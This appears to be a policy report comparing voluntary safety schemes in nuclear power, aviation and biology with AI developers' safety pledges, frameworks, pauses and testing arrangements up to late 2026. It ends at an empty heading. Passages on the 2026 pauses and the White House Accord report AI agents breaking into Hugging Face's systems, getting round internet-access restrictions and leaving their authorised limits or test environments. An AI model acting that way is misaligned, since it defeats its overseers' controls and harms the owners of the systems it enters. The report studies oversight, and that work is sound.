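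### How INPO inspects its members

An IBEW Local 97 notice to union members (2021) describes a typical inspection at the Nine Mile Point plant in New York State. Twenty evaluators spent two weeks following workers on their jobs. At a final meeting they told the plant's managers about five strengths and two areas for improvement, and a written report followed. INPO grades each plant from 1 (best) to 4. Nine Mile Point had a 2 and was hoping for a 1.

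Some of the evaluators come from other utilities, so they know the work and can take ideas back to their own companies. According to slides from a 2011 presentation at CSIS, a Washington think-tank, the industry helps write the standards but INPO has the final say. INPO briefs each utility's chief executive on the results in front of the plant's managers. At an annual conference that every member attends, it also shows the assembled chief executives how their plants rate. A chief executive whose plant has a 4 must sit among others whose plants have a 1, and the norms theory relies on this kind of embarrassment.

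INPO doesn't publish the ratings. This probably makes plant workers more candid with the evaluators, but the public can't check whether a badly rated plant has improved.

### Why nuclear operators care about one another's plants

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) presents the history of INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the nuclear industry's position after Three Mile Island, when each utility's conduct affected all the others. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* also gives this as the utilities' motive for joining. They therefore gave INPO the authority to put pressure on individual members, although they also oversee INPO themselves.

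Part of this shared fate is financial. Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners must help pay for a serious accident at anyone's plant, up to a cap. Suppose an accident causes $5 billion of damage beyond the plant's own insurance, and owners split the bill equally across 100 reactors. A utility with ten safe reactors would owe $500 million for another company's accident, so it has good reason to want other companies' plants inspected.

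Insurance may also make it very hard for plants to refuse INPO membership, even though the law doesn't require it. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insured.

The utilities also had less to lose by helping one another than most companies do. In 1979 an American utility typically had a monopoly in its region, so it could tell another utility how it had fixed a faulty valve without losing customers.

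### The Peach Bottom plant

INPO has no legal authority over its members, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991). If a utility ignores a serious warning, INPO can take the matter to the NRC, which can order a plant to close.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depends on that power. *Peach Bottom Chronology*, compiled by the local watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert, reports that in December 1984 INPO's evaluators found "clear evidence of declining performance" there and called the problems longstanding. In 1985 an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls. The plant kept running until March 1987, when the NRC learned that operators had regularly slept on duty and ordered a shutdown. INPO then took its criticism of the company's senior managers to the board, and the chief executive and the president left in 1988.

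INPO's evaluators identified the decline more than two years before the shutdown, and its pressure helped to remove the people responsible. But the company did not fix the problem in those two years. It seems to have taken INPO's warnings much more seriously once the plant was closed and losing money.

### Did INPO make plants safer?

American reactors produced a little over half of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. A plant that breaks down less often usually has fewer emergencies too, although output is not the same as safety. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, who works for INPO, calls the industry's improvement over 40 years "pretty remarkable" and gives most of the credit to the utilities' own staff.

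Nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Researchers could compare members of Responsible Care with other chemical firms, but every American nuclear operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Operators also had other reasons to improve, because the NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and, from the 1990s, competition in electricity markets made each day of lost output more expensive.

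The NRC did not think self-regulation was enough. By 1990 it had been arguing with the utilities over whether plant maintenance needed a federal rule, and it issued one in June 1991, as GAO (1990) records in an update to its review of the dispute. By then INPO had been inspecting plants for about a decade.

A successful voluntary scheme can also tempt a regulator to do less. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations instead of doing its own inspections. But the NRC had occasionally decided not to send a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry.

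Critics thought the regulator had become much too friendly with the industry. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (September 1996) argued that major safety problems were festering because utilities wouldn't fix them and the NRC lacked the resources or the will to make them. Two months later the NRC's chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson, praised INPO's work in *Enhancing Performance in a Time of Change* (1996), a speech to its annual conference, and also warned of new challenges for both organisations.

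INPO has lasted and has probably made nuclear plants safer, but it has always worked alongside a regulator that could close them. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore oil drilling after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, its co-chairman Bill Reilly said it would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation's best-known voluntary scheme collects safety information but doesn't set standards. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The crew told United, but airlines had no way to pass such a warning to one another (NASA, 2021). In December a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

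The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, opened a reporting programme in May 1975. But it realised that pilots wouldn't trust a scheme run by the agency that could suspend their licences, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. So in April 1976 it handed the work to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. The FAA still pays for the scheme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

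NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA an account of a mistake or hazard.
2. Two analysts, who are themselves experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read it within five working days. They may phone the reporter to clear up details.
3. If they see a hazard that someone needs to fix, they alert the responsible organisation without saying who reported it.
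4. They return the slip bearing the reporter's name and the date, which serves as proof of filing, and delete their own record of it.
5. They add an anonymous version of selected reports to a public database and destroy the originals.

NASA also removes company names, so an airline has less reason to discourage its pilots from reporting. According to the FAA, it is not allowed to ask NASA who filed a report, and NASA is not allowed to tell it. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

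The FAA also offers pilots something in return. It may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the pilot did not break the rule deliberately;
- the event did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unfit to fly;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years; and
- the pilot filed a report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

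An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose a pilot flies at the wrong altitude by mistake. The FAA has a 5% chance of finding out from radar records, and a suspension would cost the pilot $20,000. Staying silent therefore has an expected cost of 0.05 × $20,000 = $1,000, while a report to NASA takes perhaps half an hour and removes the risk. If the pilot had to report to the FAA without a waiver, the chance of punishment would rise from 5% to nearly 100%, so few pilots would report.

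Pilots' main selfish reason to report is to avoid suspension, so the waiver works only because the FAA suspends pilots who don't have it.

Operators must still notify the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, of accidents and certain serious incidents, according to CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*. The voluntary system mostly collects smaller errors and near misses that the compulsory one would not pick up.

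### What airlines share

Airlines run similar programmes, called Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which employees send reports to a committee that usually has one member each from the airline, the union and the FAA. If the committee accepts a report, it agrees on a remedy, such as more training, and the FAA does not seek a penalty. The committee won't accept reports of crimes or deliberate violations. Unlike in NASA's scheme, the regulator helps review the reports, so employees have to trust a written agreement instead of anonymity.

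Many airlines also analyse the data their aircraft record on every flight, for instance to find runways where crews often approach too fast. They remove the crews' identities and share the trends with the FAA, which has agreed not to use the data for enforcement except for criminal or deliberate acts. Since 2007 a joint programme has pooled such data from many airlines, so each can compare itself with the whole industry without seeing a named rival's record. Flight recorders also capture mistakes that no one reported, so they are a useful check on the voluntary reports.

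### What the reports can't show

NASA received about 400 reports a month when the system was new. In 2023 it received an average of 8,841 a month, or 106,087 over the year, which brought the total since 1976 to 2,068,784. Its staff had issued 7,436 safety alerts from these reports, about one for every 278.

The reports cannot show whether flying is becoming safer, because people choose whether to file them. Reports fell by 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, because the pandemic had grounded so many flights. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an encyclopedia entry, warns that people often mistake the reports for a statistically valid sample.

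Air traffic controllers, an even clearer example, used to file about 1% of the reports that NASA received. In 2010 and 2011, after they gained their own non-punitive programme, which sent copies of reports to NASA, their reports rose to about 10% of the previous annual total, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. The new programme, rather than a tenfold rise in carelessness, explains the increase.

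A single report can be enough to reveal a hazard. In 2023, NASA passed on a report that led the FAA to discover that two of its charts showed different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting near a navigation beacon in the Midwest. The FAA arranged a correction without needing to know how many pilots had noticed the error.

The system has lasted for decades, but it receives more reports than its staff can handle. InvestigateWest reported some years ago that staff fully processed only 20% of reports, and Linda Connell, the director at the time, said funding had been flat since 1997.

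### From a research pause to a condition of funding

Biologists in the 1970s agreed to postpone some experiments before anyone had been hurt. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University was planning to put genes from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack phoned him to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. By 1973 other researchers had found a much easier way to join DNA from different organisms, a technique known as *recombinant DNA*.

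In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists publicly asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in a new host. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the voluntary pause as "universally observed".

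About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide the next step for recombinant DNA research. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes days of argument in which experts in each field suspected that outsiders would restrict their work. On the third evening, lawyers warned the scientists that they could be liable if someone was harmed and that the government might write the rules. Fredrickson, who became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) soon afterwards, thinks the warning made them more determined to agree. The next day they voted overwhelmingly to resume the research with safeguards, and only four or five people opposed the final statement.

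An NIH committee adopted the statement within a day as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Full guidelines followed in July 1976. They matched each kind of experiment to a level of physical protection, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks and showers on the way out (P4). They also set levels of biological protection, the second of which required scientists to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million was likely to survive outside the laboratory.

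The NIH funded most recombinant DNA research, so it could enforce the guidelines by withholding grants. A university could legally refuse to follow them, but it would lose money its biologists could hardly do without. The pause had covered only some experiments and lasted about seven months, whereas the funding condition kept the safeguards in place for years. According to Fredrickson, the NIH did not substantially relax them until the end of 1978.

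*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) treats the guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves. The National Library of Medicine also credits self-regulation. Congress did leave the matter to the NIH, but Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed its own ordinance in 1977, so the Library goes too far in saying that none of the federal, state or local laws proposed at the time passed.

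Several things made restraint easier for these biologists than it would be for most companies. Scientists get credit for a discovery by publishing it, so a laboratory that broke the pause could not have claimed credit without revealing that it had done so. Rival laboratories had all stopped at the same time. Experience also soon suggested that the dangers were small, so laboratories never had to keep up burdensome precautions for decades. Because the dangers seemed small, we can infer little from the guidelines' success about how many accidents they prevented. The funding condition did not bind companies that paid for their own research.

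### When factories keep a promise to police themselves

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, looked at more ordinary businesses. They followed American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of these plants had reported their own violations to the EPA and committed to policing themselves, and the agency offered lower penalties in return. Short and Toffel examined which of these plants then improved.

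Plants were more likely to keep their promise if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on a company's wish to behave well but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

Their finding about threats is surprising, because political pressure seemed to help in the Climate Challenge programme. One explanation is that a plant facing punishment will promise anything to end the case, whereas political pressure on a whole industry lasts longer and gives each company a reason to keep up its efforts. Regular inspections may also reassure a willing company that its competitors aren't cheating. The comparison isn't an experiment, though, since regulators may choose to inspect plants that differ from the rest in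 other ways.

Past offenders, the companies that most need to improve, are the least likely to keep their promises, which limits what any voluntary scheme can do for public safety.

### What the lasting schemes have in common

| | INPO | Reporting to NASA | Recombinant DNA guidelines | Responsible Care (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of members | 22 | No membership; 106,087 reports in 2023 | About 150 scientists at Asilomar, later all NIH-funded laboratories | About 180 |
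| Shared fate | Strong: owners share accident costs and a regulator | Moderate: a crash frightens every airline's passengers | Strong: one accident could have brought strict laws | Moderate: firms share a reputation |
| Observability | Evaluators and the NRC see the results; the public does not | Radar and flight recorders catch some errors | Good for published work | A public register shows emissions; early self-assessments went unchecked |
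| Penalty | A bad rating in front of other chief executives, and perhaps trouble with insurance | No waiver for those who stay silent | Loss of grants | Expulsion, which the association did not use in the early years |
| Law in the background | The NRC can close a plant | The FAA can suspend a licence | Congress was considering bills | Pollution law, with gaps for some chemicals |

In the three schemes that lasted, a public body could take away something the participants needed for their work: a plant's permission to operate, a pilot's licence or a laboratory's grant. These schemes are therefore good evidence that voluntary effort can add to a mandate or a funding condition, but only weak evidence that it can replace one. A small membership helps people to watch one another, but it can't be essential, because NASA's scheme depends on many thousands of workers. Making performance visible is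 not enough to sustain a scheme. Anyone could look up a chemical plant's toxic emissions, but Responsible Care imposed no penalty on members whose figures were bad.

AI developers clearly meet only the condition of small numbers, since six companies signed the White House Accord. A disaster caused by one could bring strict rules for all, but they don't insure one another, and they compete much harder than regional utilities did. Outsiders rarely see their unreleased models, and the Accord carries no penalty. Developers don't need a licence, so no American regulator can withdraw one, and proposals to copy INPO for AI would also need a substitute for the NRC.

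## Have AI developers kept their voluntary safety commitments?

Large AI developers have made joint safety promises to governments four times since 2023. None of these agreements carries a legal penalty or puts a single outside body in charge of checking the companies that signed.

| Agreement | Who joined | Main promises | Check on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies at first, 16 a year later | Test models before release, protect model weights, report capabilities and limits | None |
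| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 20 companies | Publish a safety framework and hold back models whose risks stay too high | Outsiders can read the frameworks |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 companies | Control models during training and use, and have the controls audited | An auditor that each company picks |
| Paris call for AI safety and security, November 2026 | 10 companies and 6 governments | Allow some independent testing, give early warnings, shut down failing systems | Not yet settled |

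Only Anthropic and OpenAI joined all four. (*Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.)

The 2023 promises were narrower than they sound. Those that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They therefore didn't cover models slightly less powerful than GPT-4. When eight more companies joined that September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best. The companies also meant the promises to last only until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

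In the Seoul commitments, each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also promised, in the wording given by *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), to "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't bring the risks below those thresholds. But the companies chose their own thresholds, so a company could keep the promise by choosing lenient ones.

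The Paris call has the widest range of signatories. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, and companies including Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. They agreed to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to share information and early warnings. BetaKit reported that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

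### Scores for the 2023 commitments

The oldest of these agreements, the White House commitments, has been checked the most thoroughly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording the companies signed. One indicator is whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and another is whether it reports its safety evaluations.

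With 16 companies, that made 480 scores. Two researchers assigned each score separately, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Vague promises caused many of the disagreements. For instance, the companies had promised to empower their "trust and safety teams", but the text included no description of what a company would have to do.

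The average score was 52%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft shared the top score of 83%, followed by Google with 80% and Meta and Amazon with 67% each. Apple came last with 13%, but it signed only in July 2024 and so had much less time than the others.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged roughly 70%, and those that signed that September about 43%. Late joiners also did less in the Climate Challenge programme for electricity companies. But several of the September companies, such as Adobe and Salesforce, weren't mainly developers of frontier models, and some of the promises hardly applied to them.

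Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none scored full marks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators. The average for rewarding outsiders who report faults was also low, at 34%.

### What those scores leave out

Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence, so a company that had excellent security but said nothing about it would score zero. They acknowledge this, and point out that the companies had promised to publish information under just one of the eight commitments. It can also be sensible for a company to keep its security secret, since describing in detail how it guards its model weights might help a thief.

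Hidden compliance could make the 52% average too low by a fairly large amount. That average corresponds to about 251 of 480 points, and companies missed 40 of the 48 points available for weight security. If all 16 companies had secretly met every weight security indicator, the true average would be (251 + 40)/480, or about 61%.

Other scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, largely because those without models that generate either received the points automatically. Without the four indicators in that category, the overall average falls to about 46%. All 16 companies also received a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium set up by a government agency. A company could earn that point without sharing any information.

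A third problem is that the scores don't measure how much the commitments changed companies' conduct. All 16 companies published information about what their models could do, but a company selling a model has good reason to advertise the model's abilities anyway. Nobody knows how many of the 251 points the companies would have earned without the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making such commitments, companies publish a report on what they changed as a result.

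Companies can also meet a vague promise in a way that defeats its purpose. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reports that, a year after the first companies signed, Google, Microsoft and Meta had schemes that rewarded people for reporting faults, known as bug bounties, but these excluded ways of tricking a model into helping with misuse. The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer that even a scheme with many exclusions arguably met the commitment. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, complained that companies reported doing thorough adversarial testing without publishing the results.

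The change of president in January 2025 was an early test of whether companies would keep their commitments. Shortly before it, FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reported that the outlet had asked all 16 companies whether they would. Only some explicitly said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. This doesn't show that the two had dropped any commitments, but it does show how little a company owes the public under a pledge like this, since it doesn't even have to say whether the pledge still applies.

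### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The central Seoul promise is easier to check, because a company either publishes a safety framework or it doesn't. By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories, including all three from China, had not published one. One of the Chinese companies, Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no published framework in mid-2026.

Twelve companies published safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed them against 65 weighted criteria for identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. Some of the criteria came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored low. Stelling and colleagues think this may be natural in such a young field, but they found many commitments too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had done what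 it promised.

The latest broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. They used public documents, press reports and the companies' answers to a survey. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

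The institute published an earlier *AI Safety Index* in July 2025, so readers can compare results for seven of the companies over a year.

| Company | Overall score, July 2025 | Overall score, July 2026 | Grade for safety framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | D- |
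| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F |

Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which were not in the 2025 edition, scored 0.87 and 0.33. Six of the other seven companies improved slightly, while xAI's score fell. The institute also changed its indicators between the two editions, so only xAI's fall is large enough to mean much.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. The experts were very critical of this change, which worried them more than any other. All four companies' overall scores rose anyway, which was possible because only four of the 37 indicators concern safety frameworks and a company can gain points elsewhere by testing or publishing more.

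The Index has some of the same weaknesses as the scores for the 2023 commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey. Those four companies also ranked lowest. They may have the worst practices, but they also gave the experts less information to assess.

Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that let customers download and modify their models, because those customers then choose the safeguards. These are good reasons to treat the grades with caution, but they don't affect the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing old and new versions of the frameworks.

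### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the best-known of these pledges. In the first version, published in September 2023, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if their dangerous abilities outpaced its safeguards, regardless of what competitors did.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the company's safety goals, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. Anthropic thus weakened a standard while adding to what it shares. It may disclose in a Risk Report that a model is dangerous, but it isn't obliged by that finding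 to stop training the model.

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that a careful developer that stops alone lets the least careful ones set the pace and loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. The race models support part of this. In the two-developer game, a firm that keeps the standard while its rival defects earns 2 instead of 3, and the public still faces the rival's unsafe model. At Davos the month before, Dario Amodei had already expressed doubt that developers could make a joint pause enforceable.

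But the exception applies in a close race, when a pause is most needed. Armstrong and colleagues found that a leader cuts safety most when a rival is close behind. If two developers are level and each has promised to pause only if it has a significant lead, neither has to pause, however dangerous their models become. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether the exception applied, because they can't see how advanced the rivals' unreleased models are.

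The Index's experts called such changes "moving goalposts" and thought they had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argued that companies had once promised to release models only with suitable safeguards but now planned to release them even when doing so would be demonstrably unsafe. The institute recommended that Anthropic restore its earlier commitment.

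A defender could reply that a company under enough pressure would have broken the old promise anyway, and that a weaker promise it will keep is more honest. The defender may be right, but would be conceding the main criticism of voluntary pledges, that competition eventually determines what they contain.

Other developers have similar exceptions. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promised to announce any such change. OpenAI's leaders can also overrule its internal safety advisers. According to the Future of Life Institute, it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without its executives' agreement.

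These exceptions fit badly with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all signed. In the wording quoted above, the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stayed above the thresholds had no exception for competition. None of the four had to break that promise openly, because a company can rewrite its own framework before the promise restricts it. Counting broken promises would therefore make the industry's record look better than it is.

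### The pauses of 2026

In the same year that they weakened their pledges, several developers held back models or stopped training without a legal order:

- In April, Anthropic released its Mythos model only to a handful of trusted organisations, because it was so good at finding security flaws, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.
- In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as the company explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).
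- Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).
- In September, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).
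- Later that month, OpenAI paused further training after one of its AI agents got round restrictions on internet access. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These decisions are evidence that developers sometimes give something up for safety. Delaying a flagship model is expensive, and training computers cost a lot even when idle. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so its grades don't cover the summer or autumn.

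However, most of the pauses came after something had gone wrong. OpenAI's August pause followed a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months earlier. If OpenAI had been following a strong internal norm of caution, those warnings should have been enough to slow it down, but it paused only once the damage was public.

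By then OpenAI also had selfish reasons to pause. It faced a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, and another break-in would have made its legal position much worse. Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, warned investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company can be sued for a break-in whether or not it signed a safety pledge, so the pauses don't show that the pledges had any effect. The pauses resemble the improved accident record under Responsible Care, where a company's interests mostly matched the public's.

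Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos is better evidence of restraint, because the company acted before criminals could use the model. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is also better evidence, because the company made it in response to test results, although the earlier incidents had probably made it more cautious. Neither decision required the company to give up its model entirely. Anthropic still supplied Mythos to selected organisations and could widen access whenever it chose.

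By 12 June, the government had intervened and blocked Anthropic from releasing Mythos to foreigners on national security grounds. It lifted the ban on 30 June. Anthropic could not end the ban at will, as it could its own restriction on the model.

It is too early to say whether this restraint will last. The known August pauses lasted weeks, and several leading developers were dealing with security problems at the same time, so a company that paused was less likely to fall far behind. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it ended the hold on its largest training run. A harder test would come if a developer discovered a danger that no outsider knew about while a rival was about to overtake it. None of the 2026 pauses clearly met both conditions.

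The pauses show that a pledge's wording is a poor guide to what a company will do. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training within months of critics accusing them of giving up their promises to pause. But the public can't rely on a voluntary pause, because the company decides when the danger is serious enough to stop and when it is safe to start again.

### The Accord's first deadlines

The same incidents led to the White House Accord. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all reported models that reached beyond their test environments, and that the companies promised in the Accord to prevent their models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. They also accepted that turning these steps into law might later make sense, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

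President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it assigns no federal agency to supervise the companies and creates no government certification. Trump also continued to oppose federal legislation, so the companies had little reason to fear a strict national law if the Accord failed. The models of voluntary agreements suggest that a weak threat of regulation tends to produce a weak scheme. Lawsuits and state laws may supply some of the missing pressure.

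On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies to discuss how they would carry out their promises. (SpaceX, which owns xAI, attended in its place.) CNA (2026) reported the dates that the White House announced afterwards:

| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing controls over models, including controls against unexpected access to other systems |
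| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The deadlines improve on the 2023 commitments, which set no dates. A journalist can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, and the answer should be yes or no. The promise about board committees is weaker, since the companies will only "aim" to hold the meetings by the end of January.

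Companies are due to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards, so an auditor may start work with nothing definite to check. The standards are also internal to each company, so unless the companies agree on common rules at the regular meetings they have promised to hold, an auditor could approve a strict company and a lax one for meeting very different standards.

Under the Accord, the auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" and reports to a committee of the company's own board. Responsible Care's certification audits also checked whether companies' systems were in place. Introducing these audits in 2005 made no discernible difference to emissions or accidents, although the Responsible Care code may have prevented some accidents before then. An auditor of an AI developer could do better by testing the models directly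 and trying to bypass the controls, but the Accord doesn't require this.

The Accord also contains no promise to publish the auditors' findings. Outsiders may therefore learn that all six companies met the December deadline, but not whether any of their models had become safer. The White House task force can ask the companies for more, but the Accord gives it no way to compel a company that refuses.

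## Have AI developers kept sharing models and test results before release?

AI developers have mostly kept giving governments and outside testers early access to their models, and some gave more access in 2026 than before. The US government's testers kept working but stopped publishing their model assessments, so the public there learned less from this access.

### What a testing arrangement has to settle

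A promise of "early access" means little until the developer and the tester have settled six questions:

- Which version of the model does the tester get? A developer may keep training after it hands over a copy, so the released model can have abilities that the tested one lacked.
- How long before release does the tester get it?
- Which safeguards does the developer remove, and does the tester also get the finished version, which shows whether they work?
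- How much internal information comes with the model, such as training data, logs and conversations with staff?
- Who may publish the findings, and who may cut parts of them?
- Can a bad result delay the release?

The earlier outside testers get access, the more time they have to check fixes before release. Suppose testers need 10 days to run their tests, the developer needs 7 to fix the fault they find, and the testers need 4 more to check the fix. That takes 21 days, so a 30-day window leaves 9 to spare. A 14-day window lets the testers report the fault, but the developer must then either postpone the release or put out a fix that nobody outside has checked. President Trump's June order allows for access "up to" 30 days before release, so a developer can give much less.

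American testers can't delay a release under their agreements. NIST describes the agreements as supporting "voluntary product improvements", which leaves the decision to the developer. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says outside testers can't change a company's behaviour by themselves. She wants someone to be responsible for acting on failed tests, and a rule requiring companies to fix the problems testers find.

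Safety tests have limits even when developers give testers generous access. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that we may not learn much from test results about how a model behaves outside the settings where it was tested. This problem is worse for agents because they take many steps and may work alongside other agents. A tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

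### The US testing agreements

The US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) announced its first testing agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements allowed it to test the companies' major new models before and after release. MeriTalk reports that CAISI later renegotiated these agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

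The government can offer some kinds of testing that a private tester would struggle to match. Specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. For example, a tester may need secret information to judge whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon would work.

Developers also benefit from sharing. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another trick could have taken control of the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This kind of finding is easy to share because the developer wants to fix the flaw and the repair takes little work.

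CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but outsiders can't use that total to work out how often developers shared models before release. It includes tests of models already on the market, and the government did not disclose which models it had tested or what it had changed in the renegotiated agreements, according to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*. OpenAI did confirm that it had handed over GPT-5.5 before release. Without a list of models, we can't tell whether developers offered every important model or only those they expected to do well.

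### How the American results disappeared from view

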